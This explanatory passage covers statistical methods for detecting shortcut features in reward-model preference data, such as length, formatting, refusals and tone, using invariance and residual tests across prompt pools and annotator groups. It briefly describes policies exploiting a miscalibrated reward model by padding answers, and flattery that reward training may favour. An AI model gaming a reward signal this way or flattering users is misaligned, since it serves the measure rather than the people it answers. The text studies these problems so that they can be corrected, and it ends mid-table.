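An *interaction test* serves the same purpose using a single regression on all the data. The analyst fits one model in which each feature's slope is the same in every environment and another in which it can vary, then checks whether the second fits better by more than chance. The test also works when the environment is a continuous variable. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) related the weight participants gave to length to how often they had asked for shorter or longer answers in other conversations. An increase of one standard deviation in the net share of requests for shorter answers lowered the length weight by 0.78 rating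 points per standard deviation of length.

With dozens of environments, a model with *random slopes* is more informative. It treats the slopes as draws from a normal distribution and estimates that distribution's standard deviation, usually written τ. Movva and colleagues fitted such a model to individual annotators. For length in the constructed example, the variance of the three slopes is 0.163. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of that, so τ is the square root of 0.153, or about 0.39. Three pools are too few for a reliable estimate, but τ still describes the size of the variation, whereas Q can be highly significant in a very large dataset even when the slopes differ by too little to matter.

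#### Many features and too little data

Testing twenty features at the 5% level gives one false alarm on average when every slope is truly constant. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature needs p below 0.0025. Holm's method is a little less strict but controls the chance of any false alarm equally well. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, none of the tested links between participants' stated priorities and features they had not been asked about were significant after Holm's correction. The length slope in the constructed example would easily remain significant under either correction.

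The opposite error is to declare slopes equal when the test had little chance of detecting a difference. With three pools and standard errors of 0.1, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference among evenly spaced slopes only if the highest and lowest are at least about 0.44 apart. It would usually miss a real change from 0.6 to 0.4, so the analyst should also report confidence intervals for the differences. The formatting slopes for advice and coding differ by 0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.32, so the true difference could still be fairly large.

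The analyst needs at least 400 comparisons per pool to get a standard error of 0.1, if choices are close to even and the feature is unrelated to the others. Quadrupling the data halves the standard error. If the other features explain half of the variation in length, the analyst needs twice as many comparisons for the same precision. Features that rarely differ within a pair also need more comparisons. A yes-or-no feature that differs in only 27% of pairs would need about 1,500 per pool.

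### A stable model slope and the residual test

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on all three pools together, and it learns a length slope of 0.47 in each of them. A large reward model sees the prompt and could in principle learn a different slope for each pool, but this one hasn't. Its slopes pass the invariance test perfectly, and yet they are wrong in two of the three pools:

| Pool | Human slope | Model slope | Human minus model | Annotators picking the longer response | Model's prediction |
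|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 71% | 62% |
| Coding | 0.40 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 60% | 62% |
| Trivia | 0.10 | 0.47 | −0.37 | 52% | 62% |

The percentages are for pairs that differ only in length, by one standard deviation. The model under-rewards length by 0.43 in the advice pool and over-rewards it by 0.37 in the trivia pool. A policy trained against this model will learn to pad its trivia answers, even though annotators in that pool barely care about length. A model slope that is stable across pools therefore doesn't show that the model is free of the length shortcut.

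The *residual test* detects this error directly. In each environment, the analyst fits the annotators' choices to the reward model's score margin m and the feature difference d together:

P(annotator picks A) = σ(a·m + c·d).

If the feature already has the same weight in the margin as it has for annotators, it adds nothing and *c* is zero. Otherwise *c* equals the human slope minus *a* times the model slope, as long as the model and the annotators weigh everything else the same way. The coefficient *a* corrects for scores that are too spread out or too bunched together. In the example *a* is 1, so *c* is 0.43 for advice, −0.07 for coding and −0.37 for trivia. If the standard errors stay near 0.1, the advice and trivia values are clearly different from zero and the coding value isn't.

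The analyst has to fit this regression separately in each pool. The errors average out to zero across the three pools, so a single fit to the combined data would detect almost nothing. The analyst should also use comparisons that the reward model did not train on, because a model can memorise labels, and its margins would then predict those labels better than new ones.

The residual test can also find errors that are the same in every pool. In the egg example, the human slope was 0.3 per 100 words and the model slope was 0.5. If both slopes were the same in every pool, an invariance test would find nothing wrong, but c would be −0.2 in each pool. The annotators' choices are still the standard, so c is zero for a model that has exactly copied their taste for long answers.

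### Noisier labels shrink every slope

Imagine that a careful group and a hurried group of annotators judge the same pairs and produce these slopes, again with standard errors of 0.1:

| Feature | Careful group | Hurried group | Q | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy | 1.2 | 0.6 | 18 | 0.00002 |
| Length ÷ accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |

Both slopes differ between the groups, but both groups give accuracy twice the weight of length. The only difference may be that the hurried group makes more random errors. A logistic regression measures slopes relative to the amount of randomness in the choices, so doubling the randomness halves every slope. Allison warned sociologists about this problem in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*. It affects both separate regressions and interaction tests.

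Allison's example concerned the promotion of male and female biochemists to associate professor. Williams (2024), in a handout also called *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, reports that the coefficient for duration was 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women, a ratio of 0.74. The ratio for the intercepts was almost the same, at 0.76. Greater randomness among the women's outcomes would shrink their coefficients by a common factor in this way.

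Comparing ratios of slopes, such as length divided by accuracy, can solve this because the randomness cancels out. But the ratios are also uncertain, and *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a review of studies in which people chose between hypothetical options, found that some studies reported them without confidence intervals. In the table above, if the errors in the two slopes are unrelated, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 0.32 to 0.68 in the careful group and 0.13 to 0.87 in the hurried group. The hurried group could therefore have quite different priorities from the careful group.

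The alternative is to fit a *scale* for each environment. Every environment then has the same underlying slopes β, multiplied by its own positive number s:

slope of feature j in environment e = sₑ × βⱼ.

*Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* models the scale as an exponential function of known factors, such as task type, which keeps it positive. The analyst sets one environment's scale to 1, then tests whether slopes that vary freely across environments fit better than one shared set of slopes multiplied by each environment's scale. With K environments and F features, this test has (K − 1)(F − 1) degrees of freedom. With only one feature it has none, so the analyst can't distinguish a change in that feature's weight from a change in noise.

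Even with many features, the separation depends on an assumption, because a group that cares half as much about everything makes the same choices as a group that makes twice as many random errors of this kind. Davis, Burton and Kragt repeat a warning from the literature on choice experiments that differences in scale and preference may be impossible to tell apart, even in models that allow for both.

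Whether the shrinkage matters depends on what the developer wants to know. The hurried annotators' smaller slope is correct for predicting how often they will pick the longer response, but misleading for judging whether the two groups have different priorities. Kuha and Mills re-examine the common belief that comparing groups in this way is a problem. The residual test is fairly robust to noise. If the reward model has learned the careful group's slopes, the coefficient a drops to 0.5 in the hurried group, while c stays at zero.

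### Badly measured quality inflates the length slope

Holding quality fixed works only if the analyst has measured it well. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) shows the problem in a simulation where a hidden factor makes responses both better and longer. People's preferences depend only on the quality of the content, which has a weight of 2, while length has a weight of 0. A regression on a noisy measure of quality and the exact length nevertheless gives length a weight of about 0.53.

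This happens because length helps predict the part of quality that the noisy measure misses. Fokoué proposes a "causal" reward model that reduces the weight on length to about zero by first removing from both quality and preference everything that length can predict. But as described, the method would seem to do this even if people really did like long answers.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the same problem with ice cream. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt only reduced it to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths after controlling for the ratings.

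More data makes this worse, because a larger sample makes a false effect easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the 5% level would find an effect that wasn't there. *Reliability* here means the share of a measure's variation that reflects the real quantity:

| Sample size | Correlations between the real quantities | False effects at reliability 0.8 | False effects at reliability 0.4 |
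|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

Preference datasets are often at the large end of this range.

For a linear regression, the size of the false slope has a simple formula. Let β be the true weight on quality, ρ the correlation between quality and length, and α the reliability of the quality measure, with quality and length both in standard deviations. If length has no real effect, its estimated slope is

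βρ(1 − α) / (1 − αρ²).

With β = 1 and α = 0.7, the false length slope is 0.18 in a pool where better answers tend to be longer (ρ = 0.5) and −0.06 in a pool where they tend to be slightly shorter (ρ = −0.2). With enough data, an invariance test would flag length as unstable, even though the annotators ignore it in both pools. If ρ were the same in every pool, the false slope would look like a stable preference for long answers.

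The residual test has the same weakness. A reward model's margin is a noisy measure of what annotators see in a response, so length can help predict their choices without influencing them. A nonzero c still shows that the score leaves out information, but it doesn't show that annotators care about length.

Better measurement helps most, ideally with an answer key. Where none exists, the analyst can average the scores of several independent graders. With two graders, each with a reliability of 0.7, the average has a reliability of 0.82, and the false slope falls from 0.18 to 0.11. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly. If the reliability is unknown, the analyst can still use such a model to find how low it would have to be for measurement error to explain the whole length slope.

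Averaging removes only the errors that graders don't share. If two language models both overrate long answers, averaging their scores keeps that error. The analyst will then attribute some of the annotators' preference for length to quality, and the estimated length slope will be too small rather than too large. Before relying on a model grader, the analyst can give it pairs of equally correct short and long answers and check whether it rates them the same.

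## Prompt pools as environments

A reward model's training data covers only the prompts people happened to write. Suppose most of them ask for personal advice, where people usually prefer warm answers. The data can't show whether people would also prefer warm answers about tax law, but a second pool of tax prompts can. If the human slope for warmth drops to zero in that pool, warmth is a candidate shortcut, and a reward model that rewards it everywhere may favour friendly tax answers over better ones.

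A pool gives a slope only for features that differ within its pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that work-related prompts tend to get formal answers. Informal answers are rare in such a pool, so it provides little evidence about tone.

The way developers generate responses also matters. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differed mostly in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. An analyst could therefore estimate few of the same slopes in both datasets.

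### Seven datasets compared

Movva and colleagues analysed seven preference datasets in all, and concentrated on five:

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Anything users want to ask | Language models | The users who asked |
| Community Alignment | Conversations about values | One language model, asked for diverse answers | Annotators |
| PRISM | Conversations about values, often on contentious topics | 21 language models | The annotators who asked |
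| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | Requests for help, and attempts to provoke harmful answers | Language models | Annotators |
| Reddit | Posts on many forums | Comments by people | Reddit users, through upvotes |

The other two were PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety, and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open language model.

After finding features with a sparse autoencoder, they fitted a logistic regression for one feature at a time:

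P(annotator picks A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the difference in the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is an intercept. Without the control for length, many of the features that predict choices are proxies for length. The regression doesn't control for any other features, so overlapping features can reflect the same effect. On LMArena, for example, refusals and cautious, noncommittal answers both did badly, but many refusals are cautious.

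They reported each effect as a change in win rate, which is how much more often response A wins when it has more of the feature than B, compared with when it has less. A change of 19 points means that, between responses of equal length, the one with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and the other 40.5%. Some of the results were:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) |
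|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Tulu 3 | Uses no headings, lists or bold | −13 |

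Refusing was the most disliked feature on LMArena, whereas HH-RLHF annotators preferred responses that deflected unethical requests. Movva and colleagues found that in the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the losing response had usually been right to refuse. Even within HH-RLHF, the value of deflecting depends on the prompt, since responses that deflected or expressed uncertainty instead of answering directly lost 14 points.

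The LMArena preference carries over to reward models. Movva and colleagues trained one on the LMArena data and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench2. It was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the rest of the benchmark.

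Each dataset had its own autoencoder, so similar-sounding features in two datasets may not be the same. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues chose twelve general features and took 10,000 response pairs from each of the five main datasets, then had a language model judge which response in each pair showed more of each feature. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, but in PRISM informality lowered the predicted win rate more than any other feature. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, while Community Alignment annotators disliked them.

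Jokes, informality and refusals would fail an invariance test across these datasets, so they are candidate shortcuts. For refusals, most developers would presumably want the preference found in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

These effects are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features cause annotators' choices. But there is some evidence that annotators notice the features. About 60% of the written explanations the researchers checked in Community Alignment mentioned at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

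### The same sign with different sizes

Structured formatting looks more stable than jokes or refusals. Movva and colleagues name it as one of two features that consistently predict preference, along with giving a direct, relevant answer. Formatting would pass a test that checked only whether its effect had the same sign across prompt pools, but an invariance test also compares effect sizes, and formatting could easily fail that comparison.

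We can compare the effect sizes by converting the changes in win rate to log-odds. This gives ln(59.5/40.5), or about 0.38, for headings and lists on LMArena, 1.05 for lists on Community Alignment, and 0.26 for formatting in the Tulu 3 data, so the largest effect is about four times the smallest. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.1, Cochran's Q would be about 36, far above the 5.99 threshold for three environments. Some of this spread may come from differences in how the autoencoders define formatting.

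Even the sign of the effect depends on how the feature is defined. Features for answering without lists had small positive effects on LMArena (+6 points) and in PRISM (+5). These features also cover giving a single answer instead of several options or steps, which may be what people liked.

A feature can also fail a sign test but pass an equality test. If its slope is 0.05 in one pool and −0.05 in another, each with a standard error of 0.1, the signs differ but Q is only 0.5. The data are then consistent with a slope of zero in both pools.

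The sign of the formatting slope shows which way optimisation will push, and that push is a problem if formatting is a constant shortcut. The slope's size affects whether the reward model gives formatting the right weight. A model that learned one average slope would reward lists too little on Community Alignment and too much on the Tulu 3 data.

### Varying only the prompts

The seven datasets differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so a joke might do well on Reddit because of the questions people post there, because people write better jokes than language models, or because Reddit users like jokes more than paid annotators do.

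A cleaner design changes the prompts and keeps as much else as possible the same:

1. Collect prompts from several sources, such as advice, coding and trivia, from people who won't judge the responses.
2. Have the same language models answer all of them with the same settings.
3. Select pairs so that the differences in length and other features cover a similar range in each pool.
4. Give every annotator a random sample from every pool, with the same instructions.
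5. Measure each feature by one definition throughout.

Randomly assigning annotators to pools stops those who like lists from ending up mostly in the coding pool. Selecting pairs by their features is safe as long as it happens before anyone labels them.

The responses still change with the prompts in this design, and the models may be better at trivia than at coding. Rewording the prompt while keeping the same responses avoids this problem. For example, half the annotators could see the ten-word and 110-word answers about boiling an egg with the original question, and the other half could see them with "I've never cooked before, so please explain" added to the question. If the longer answer wins more often in the second group, by more than chance would explain, the prompt made the difference. This method works only when both answers suit both prompts, so it can't compare recipes with tax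 law.

An easier option is to split an existing dataset by topic. Splitting LMArena this way keeps the website and the voting method the same, but the people who ask for code may have different tastes from those who ask for stories. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so an analyst could use only annotators who contributed to both pools and compare each person's choices across them. This is worth doing because Movva and colleagues found that annotators in that dataset differ a lot, especially over lists.

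### When a changing slope is a false alarm

Even this design will flag some features that annotators judge sensibly. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conciseness example, the reward follows a quadratic curve with a different best value for each task. Applied to length, with L for the length of a response, L* for the ideal length and b for how quickly the reward falls away from it, the curve is

reward = −b(L − L*)².

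Subtracting the rewards of two responses with lengths L_A and L_B gives

reward difference = 2b(L* − M)(L_A − L_B),

where M is the average of the two lengths. So the slope for length is 2b(L* − M). It depends on the task, through L*, and on how long the responses happen to be, through M. Here are some constructed pools, with lengths in hundreds of words and b = 0.1:

| Pool | Ideal length | Average length of the pair | Slope per 100 words |
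|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 400 words | 150 words | 0.5 |
| Stories by wordier models | 400 words | 500 words | −0.2 |
| Summaries | 50 words | 150 words | −0.2 |

Annotators follow the same rule in all three pools, but the invariance test would flag length when comparing the two story pools, which share the same task. It would find no difference between the wordier stories and the summaries, even though their ideal lengths are very different.

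Adding the difference in squared length to the regression removes the false alarm between the two story pools. The coefficient on this term is −b, or −0.1, in every pool. The coefficient on length becomes 2bL*, which is 0.8 in both story pools and 0.1 for summaries. It still differs between stories and summaries because the tasks really differ.

The analyst still has to decide whether that difference is reasonable. Prompts that state a word limit provide one check, because the ideal length is known. If annotators prefer a 400-word summary when the user asked for 50 words, their preference does not reflect what the task requires.

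### A topic that annotators disliked because it was irrelevant

On Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options lost 34 points. Movva and colleagues read some of the pairs and attributed the loss to advice the user hadn't asked for. A user who wanted outfit ideas for a formal event got advice to rent or buy second-hand. Another wanted help building a website, and the response began with hosting companies that use renewable energy. The language model probably brought up the environment because it had to produce answers with diverse values. Disapproval of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the loss, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

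The annotators' choices make sense, but a reward model could learn the wrong rule from them. "Sustainability is bad" and "irrelevant advice is bad" fit these pairs about equally well. Splitting the data into fashion, websites and careers wouldn't distinguish the two rules, because sustainability is irrelevant in all three and the slope would be negative in each.

To separate them, the analyst needs a pool of prompts that ask about the environment, such as how to travel across Europe with low emissions. The human slope for mentioning sustainability should be positive in this pool. If the reward model's slope is still negative, the residual test will show a large positive c in the new pool. In this case, the human slope should change between pools, so the model's stable slope is the error. A better feature would be whether the response brings up something the user didn't ask about, which should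 have a negative human slope in both pools.

### Treating preferences that ignore the prompt as artefacts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) take almost the opposite approach. They divide the reasons for a choice into a *contextual signal*, which depends on the prompt and the responses, and *context-free artefacts*, which depend only on the responses. The artefacts, which they think a reward model should ignore, include length, bold text and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:".

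Ordinary training often can't separate the two, because both responses in a pair are on topic. If the longer response wins 80% of the time, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. Liu and colleagues therefore add pairs that include responses borrowed from other prompts, a method they call robust reward model training (RRM). They label the new pairs by rule:

- A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one, even if annotators rejected it in its original pair.
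- Two borrowed responses tie.

For the question about eggs, the ten-word answer now beats a long, well-formatted guide to changing a bicycle tyre. For a question about tyres, the short and long egg answers tie. Length predicts the winner much less reliably in these new pairs.

They applied this to 700,000 comparisons from eight sources, keeping added pairs that an ordinary reward model predicted badly, which made 2.4 million in all. About 60% of the preferred responses were the longer ones in the original data, and the enlarged data were close to balanced. Their models read both responses together and predict the winner instead of scoring each response separately. The table compares the ordinary model with the one trained on the enlarged data, using the benchmark RewardBench and best-of-64 sampling:

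| Measure | Ordinary training | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Length of the selected responses | 2,992 characters | 1,770 characters |
| Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | 40.5% | 62.8% |

Liu and colleagues also planted an artefact by adding the stock opening to 10% of the preferred responses in training. In best-of-N sampling, the RRM model selected responses with that opening less often than the ordinary model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also describes the augmentation as effective.

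These are large improvements, but the method doesn't guarantee that artefacts stop mattering. Liu and colleagues argue that the added pairs remove the causal link from artefacts to labels. But the original pairs are still in the training data with their original labels, so a flexible model could learn to reward length only when both responses are on topic, which is nearly always the case in use. Accuracy on reasoning also fell by four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that context-free artefacts matter less in maths and coding.

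A language model trained on the RRM model's preferences had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5%, and leaving out the ties lowered this only to 51.7%. Most of the benefit seems to come from pairs that compare a response written for the prompt with a borrowed one.

Some context-free properties are worth rewarding. Fluent, coherent language raised the win rate by 43 points in the Tulu 3 data, and a neutral tone without profanity raised it by 14 on HH-RLHF. Neither property depends much on the prompt, but few developers would call fluency a shortcut. Under the tie rule, however, a fluent borrowed response has no advantage over a garbled one.

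It is also hard to tell from the data how much people's preferences depend on the prompt. Movva and colleagues predicted choices from embeddings of the responses alone and scored 0.717 on average, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Including the prompt and its interactions with the responses raised the average only to 0.726, although the gain on HH-RLHF was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674. These figures may understate how much prompts matter, because responses often reveal what the user asked. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" shows the destination and the budget.

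### Finding preferences specific to some prompts

A reward for refusing could be a sensible safeguard or a bad habit, depending on which prompts it applies to. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, developed a way to tell by examining the preference data before training. They studied Dolci, an open preference dataset, using features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the internal states of a language model. They grouped features that tend to occur in the same prompts, and separately grouped response features that tend to change together between rejected and preferred responses. For each prompt cluster and group of response features, they calculated

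Δ = average difference inside the cluster − average difference outside it,

where "difference" means how much stronger the features are in the preferred response than in the rejected one. If refusals have a large Δ for unsafe requests, the data probably teach a useful safeguard. A large Δ for harmless requests for advice suggests that the data teach the model to refuse too much.

A second analysis grouped the pairs by what their responses discuss instead of by prompt, and used the same subtraction. Bhalla and colleagues explain that preferred responses may show more of many features simply because they are longer, and that subtracting the average outside the cluster removes this baseline. But the subtraction also removes any shortcut that is constant across clusters, so the analysis misses it, as an invariance test would. If preferred responses have two more bullets than rejected ones in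 every cluster, Δ for bullets is zero in every cluster.

Bhalla and colleagues want users to be able to tell whether a behaviour is rewarded only in sensible contexts or is a "spurious global correlate" of preference. This requires measuring both the average difference over the whole dataset and how much it varies between clusters. A feature with a large average difference that varies little is a global correlate, but it may not be spurious.

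To test their predictions, they trained a language model on Dolci with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The analysis by response topic predicted the changes in the model's responses better (R² = 0.9) than the analysis by prompt (R² = 0.58), perhaps because many prompt clusters contain only about 0.1% of the data. The prompt analysis still identified some odd habits that the model acquired, such as going along with users' speculative physics and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. The response-topic analysis found pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests, and the model scored worse on safety after training.

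The differences are averages, and Δ doesn't control for length or correctness. A large Δ in a cluster is therefore a reason to estimate the slope there, using a regression that includes the other features.

### Which relations should stay constant

Liu and colleagues distrust a preference that stays the same whatever the prompt, but such a preference passes an invariance test. The two approaches are compatible once the analyst separates properties of the response alone from its relation to the prompt. Length is a property of the response alone, since a script can count words without seeing the prompt. Whether a response answers the question depends on the prompt too, because the same text about eggs can answer one question but not another.

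| Feature | Same slope in every pool | Slope changes between pools |
|---|---|---|
| Length | May be a general taste for long answers | May follow the needs of each task, or may be a shortcut |
| Answers the question asked | What developers would hope to see | Suggests a problem with the labels or the measurement, or a different labelling objective |

A constant slope across prompt pools is reassuring for "answers the question asked", which people should want whatever the topic. It is less reassuring for length, because different tasks need different lengths. If annotators reward an extra 100 words equally in trivia and in stories, they may be ignoring the task.

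Whether a feature depends on the prompt doesn't settle whether it is a shortcut. Fluency depends only on the response and is usually part of what the reward model is meant to reward. Agreement with the user's stated opinion depends on the prompt as well, yet it can be flattery. RRM would do little to discourage this flattery, because a response that flatters the user is on topic and so is preferred to any response borrowed from another prompt.

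A developer can check how much of a reward model's preference doesn't depend on the prompt by pairing the answers with mismatched prompts, which Liu and colleagues mention as a way to estimate artefact bias. In the egg example, the reward model preferred the longer answer by a margin of 1.0. The developer could score the same two answers as replies to a question about bicycle tyres. The preference has little to do with the question about eggs if the margin stays near 1.0, but depended on the prompt if the margin drops to zero.

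Off-topic answers are unlike most of a reward model's training data, so the developer should average over many mismatched prompts. Fluency and politeness, as well as length, could keep a margin high. Regressing the remaining margins on the measured features would show how much length contributes.

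## Annotator groups as environments

Comparing prompt pools shows whether a preference depends on what people ask, but we also need to compare annotator groups to see whether it depends on who is choosing. For example, lists might win in every prompt pool because most annotators like them, even if a sizeable minority would rather read paragraphs.

### Ways to group annotators

| Grouping | What a difference in slopes can reveal | What can get in the way |
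|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | How widely tastes vary, without guessing in advance who differs | There is little data on each person |
| Age, education, country or politics | Preferences that vary with background | The groups may write different prompts |
| Experts and lay users | Qualities or errors that only trained readers notice | Experts ask about different topics |
| Recruitment waves | Effects of a change in recruitment or instructions | The mix of people may change too |
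| People and model judges | Habits of the judge that readers don't share | Many verdicts from one judge are still one judge's opinion |

The analyst should define the groups without looking at which responses the annotators picked. Separating annotators who usually picked the longer response from those who usually picked the shorter one would produce different length slopes even if everyone had chosen at random.

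The analyst also needs each annotator's individual labels. Developers often combine these by majority vote, so if three out of five annotators preferred a list, the published label may record only a preference for the list. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, previously available only in combined form.

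### One slope for each annotator

Many of Community Alignment's annotators judged enough conversations for their individual slopes to be estimated. Movva and colleagues used a random-slopes model to estimate how much these annotators differ on each feature. They first fitted their usual regression, which controls for length, to each person's choices, then estimated the mean and standard deviation τ of the slopes, after allowing for sampling error.

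These are the five features with the largest spread:

| What the response does | Mean slope | τ | Annotators with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts a text in loose prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Gives practical suggestions without turning to ethics or philosophy | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
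| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

Movva and colleagues estimated the 18%. The other percentages follow from the means and standard deviations under the model's assumption that the slopes are normally distributed.

Annotators differ most on paragraphs versus lists, with almost twice the spread of the next feature. When two responses are equally long and one has more prose by one standard deviation, an annotator with the average slope picks the one with more prose 41% of the time. An annotator one τ below the average picks it 31% of the time, and one τ above, 51%. A single slope for the whole dataset would describe only the average annotator. If a dataset had equal numbers of people with slopes of 0.8 and −0.8, that single slope would be zero, and formatting would seem to have no effect on anyone's choices.

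The 18% comes from a normal curve fitted to people's slopes, not from a count of people. The curve could extend past zero even if everyone disliked paragraphs, some mildly and others intensely. But random errors can't explain a true reversal, because they shrink a slope towards zero without changing its sign.

Some evidence suggests that the differences are real. Movva and colleagues fitted a shared set of slopes to annotators who had made relatively few choices. For each of the other annotators, they adjusted only the slope for paragraphs versus lists, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of the person's remaining choices by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. Noisier choices would shrink all of a person's slopes together, so a gain from adjusting just one suggests a difference in taste. The ranking of features by τ was also fairly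 stable, with a correlation of 0.77 between two random halves of the annotators.

#### Demographic groups

Movva and colleagues also tested whether slopes vary across demographic groups. The slope for paragraphs against lists varied with age, education and gender. The slope for sustainability varied with country and politics. Annotators may have disliked the topic mostly because it was irrelevant, but their political views seem to have played some part.

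The p-values in these tests are very small (10⁻⁸ for education and lists), but they may overstate the evidence. The regression has no term for individual annotators, although each person made many choices. With n annotators in a group and m comparisons each, the standard error of the group's average slope is roughly

√(τ²/n + 4/(nm)).

The first term comes from differences between people, and a regression that treats every comparison as independent leaves it out. The second is the usual sampling error for nearly even choices and a standardised feature. Take two groups of 100 people who each make 100 comparisons, with τ = 0.42. The usual standard error for the difference between the groups is 0.028, but the correct one is 0.066. A difference of 0.1 would look highly significant with the usual standard error (3.5 standard errors) but is well within chance with the correct one (1.5).

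The formula also implies that a labelling budget is better spent on more people than on more comparisons per person. Quadrupling the comparisons per person only reduces each group's standard error from 0.047 to 0.043. Doubling the number of people costs half as much and reduces it to 0.033.

### Taste, objectives, errors and noise

A real difference between two groups can have several explanations, and each predicts something different:

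| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The groups have different tastes | People make the same choices when they see the pairs again, and stand by them after learning the facts |
| They are judging by different objectives | The difference disappears when both groups get the same explicit instructions |
| One group is making errors | Its choices change once it sees an answer key or an expert's corrections |
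| One group's labels are noisier | All its slopes are smaller by the same factor, and its members often contradict themselves on repeated pairs |

Showing annotators the same pair twice helps separate differences in taste from noise, which can look identical in pooled data. If lists win 60% of comparisons with paragraphs, it may be that 60% of people always choose lists, or that everyone chooses lists 60% of the time. In the first case, a person who sees the same pair twice makes the same choice both times. In the second, the two choices match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). People may remember their first answer, so the analyst should leave a gap between the two showings.

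Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the responses. Their two datasets have between three and five annotators for each pair. People disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent. The main causes were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
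| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request, which the responses read differently | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems or stories | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have more than one cause. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or an unclear request influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that it is therefore a mistake to treat dissenting labels as noise. The evidence for taste is good, but the study probably understates carelessness. The researchers inferred the causes instead of asking the annotators, and their list has no category for clicking the wrong button. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reason the annotators disagreed will usually find one.

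If developers want to give each user their preferred format, one average slope for lists is wrong for the 18% who prefer paragraphs, but if they want accuracy, lists are a shortcut for everyone. Developers may also decide not to adapt models to some real differences in preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, treats the ability to represent diverse preferences as an intermediate step and doesn't recommend steering models towards all of them. Movva and colleagues similarly suggest adapting to each user's taste in formatting, which carries little risk, but not to their politics.

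### Hidden context

Ordinary reward models don't receive the annotator's identity, so training has to combine conflicting preferences into one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies how training combines them. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the objective they were judging by, facts only they could see, or the random lapses that make people inconsistent.

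Their main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users come from wealthier families and would rather see something else. Here is a version with invented values for how much each kind of content helps:

| Users | Share | Value of Pell Grant information | Value of other content |
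|---|---|---|---|
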